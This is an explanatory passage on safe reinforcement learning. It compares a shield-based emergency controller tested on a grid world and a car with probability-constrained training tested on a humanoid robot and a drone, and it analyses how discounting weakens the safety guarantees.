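Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations. In one, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid must get past three hazardous cells to reach a goal while some of its moves go astray at random. In the other, a car must drive past a barrier of hazards, with the problem reduced to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. In both, the emergency controller chooses between a "normal" mode and a "shield" mode that blocks every dangerous move. Training took 150,000 steps for the grid and 300,000 for the car, and was repeated with 100 random seeds. They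 calculated what the learned policies would do within 60 decisions. The new algorithm reached the goal with high probability and never entered an unsafe state, whereas two earlier methods with discounted objectives reached the goal less often and frequently violated safety.

Neither test involves a system that is certain to fail. The shield always works, so any policy that keeps it on stays safe forever, and the largest survival factor is exactly 1. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the car simulation also breaks the assumption that every safe state can lead to every other.

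A system with rare but unavoidable failures would be much harder to learn. The running example leaves its limits only about four times in 300,000 steps, which is too few to reliably distinguish its survival factor of 0.9999852 from a slightly better one. The algorithm also changes its emergency action in a state only if the new score is better by more than a set margin. If survival factors differ only in the fifth decimal place, the margin would have to be smaller than that difference, or the algorithm would never switch to the safer action.

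### Probability constraints on a humanoid and a drone

Engineers can also set the horizon directly and require the system to stay safe until it ends with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This requirement needs neither a discount nor a policy that stays safe forever. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues developed a method for it in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) and tested related policies on a walking humanoid robot and a small drone. At each update, the program calculates the policy change that a standard learning method would make. It accepts this change if it satisfies the constraint according to estimates from simulated runs, and otherwise uses the closest change that does. Mestres and colleagues prove that a policy that starts out safe stays close to satisfying the constraint throughout training, with a probability that decreases in proportion to the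 number of updates.

The robot experiments trained on a discounted cost at every step, with g = 0.99 and runs of 10 seconds. Training on the probability itself tended to stall, perhaps because each run then supplies only one piece of information, whether it failed.

They also prove how much this substitution can weaken the guarantee. Without a discount, their cost limit ensures that the failure probability is at most δ. With a discount, the bound becomes κδ, where for n steps

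κ = (1 − gⁿ) / (n(1 − g)gⁿ⁻¹).

For the humanoid, n is 500 and δ is 10%, so κ is about 30 and the bound on the failure probability is about 300%. For the drone, n is 1,000 and δ is 5%, so κ is about 2,300. Both bounds exceed 100%, so neither gives any information. A discount factor of 0.9975 would have kept the humanoid's bound at 2δ, or 20%. Dividing the allowed cost by κ would restore the full guarantee at any discount factor, but it would make the drone's limit 2,300 times as strict.

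The training program added up costs over only 24 or 32 steps, between about a quarter and two thirds of a second, which is an even shorter horizon than the discount suggests. Each stretch of steps began wherever the simulated robots were, so states late in a run also served as starting points. This probably explains why such a short horizon worked as well as it did.

The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its height and, when walking, on its tilt and balance. In simulation, far fewer runs violated a limit with this method than with the standard learning method, and final rewards were similar. On the squatting task, the method was also safer than two established constrained-learning methods, and it earned more reward than one and about as much as the other. Adding a penalty to the reward worked equally well once Mestres and colleagues had found the right weight for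 it, but that weight varied greatly between tasks. The real robot squatted and crawled within its height limits, and the real drone avoided two approaching obstacles.

All of these results are for 10-second runs. If a robot just meets the 10% limit and its risk stays the same in each later 10-second period, it has a 53% chance of lasting a minute without a violation and about a 0.2% chance of lasting ten minutes.
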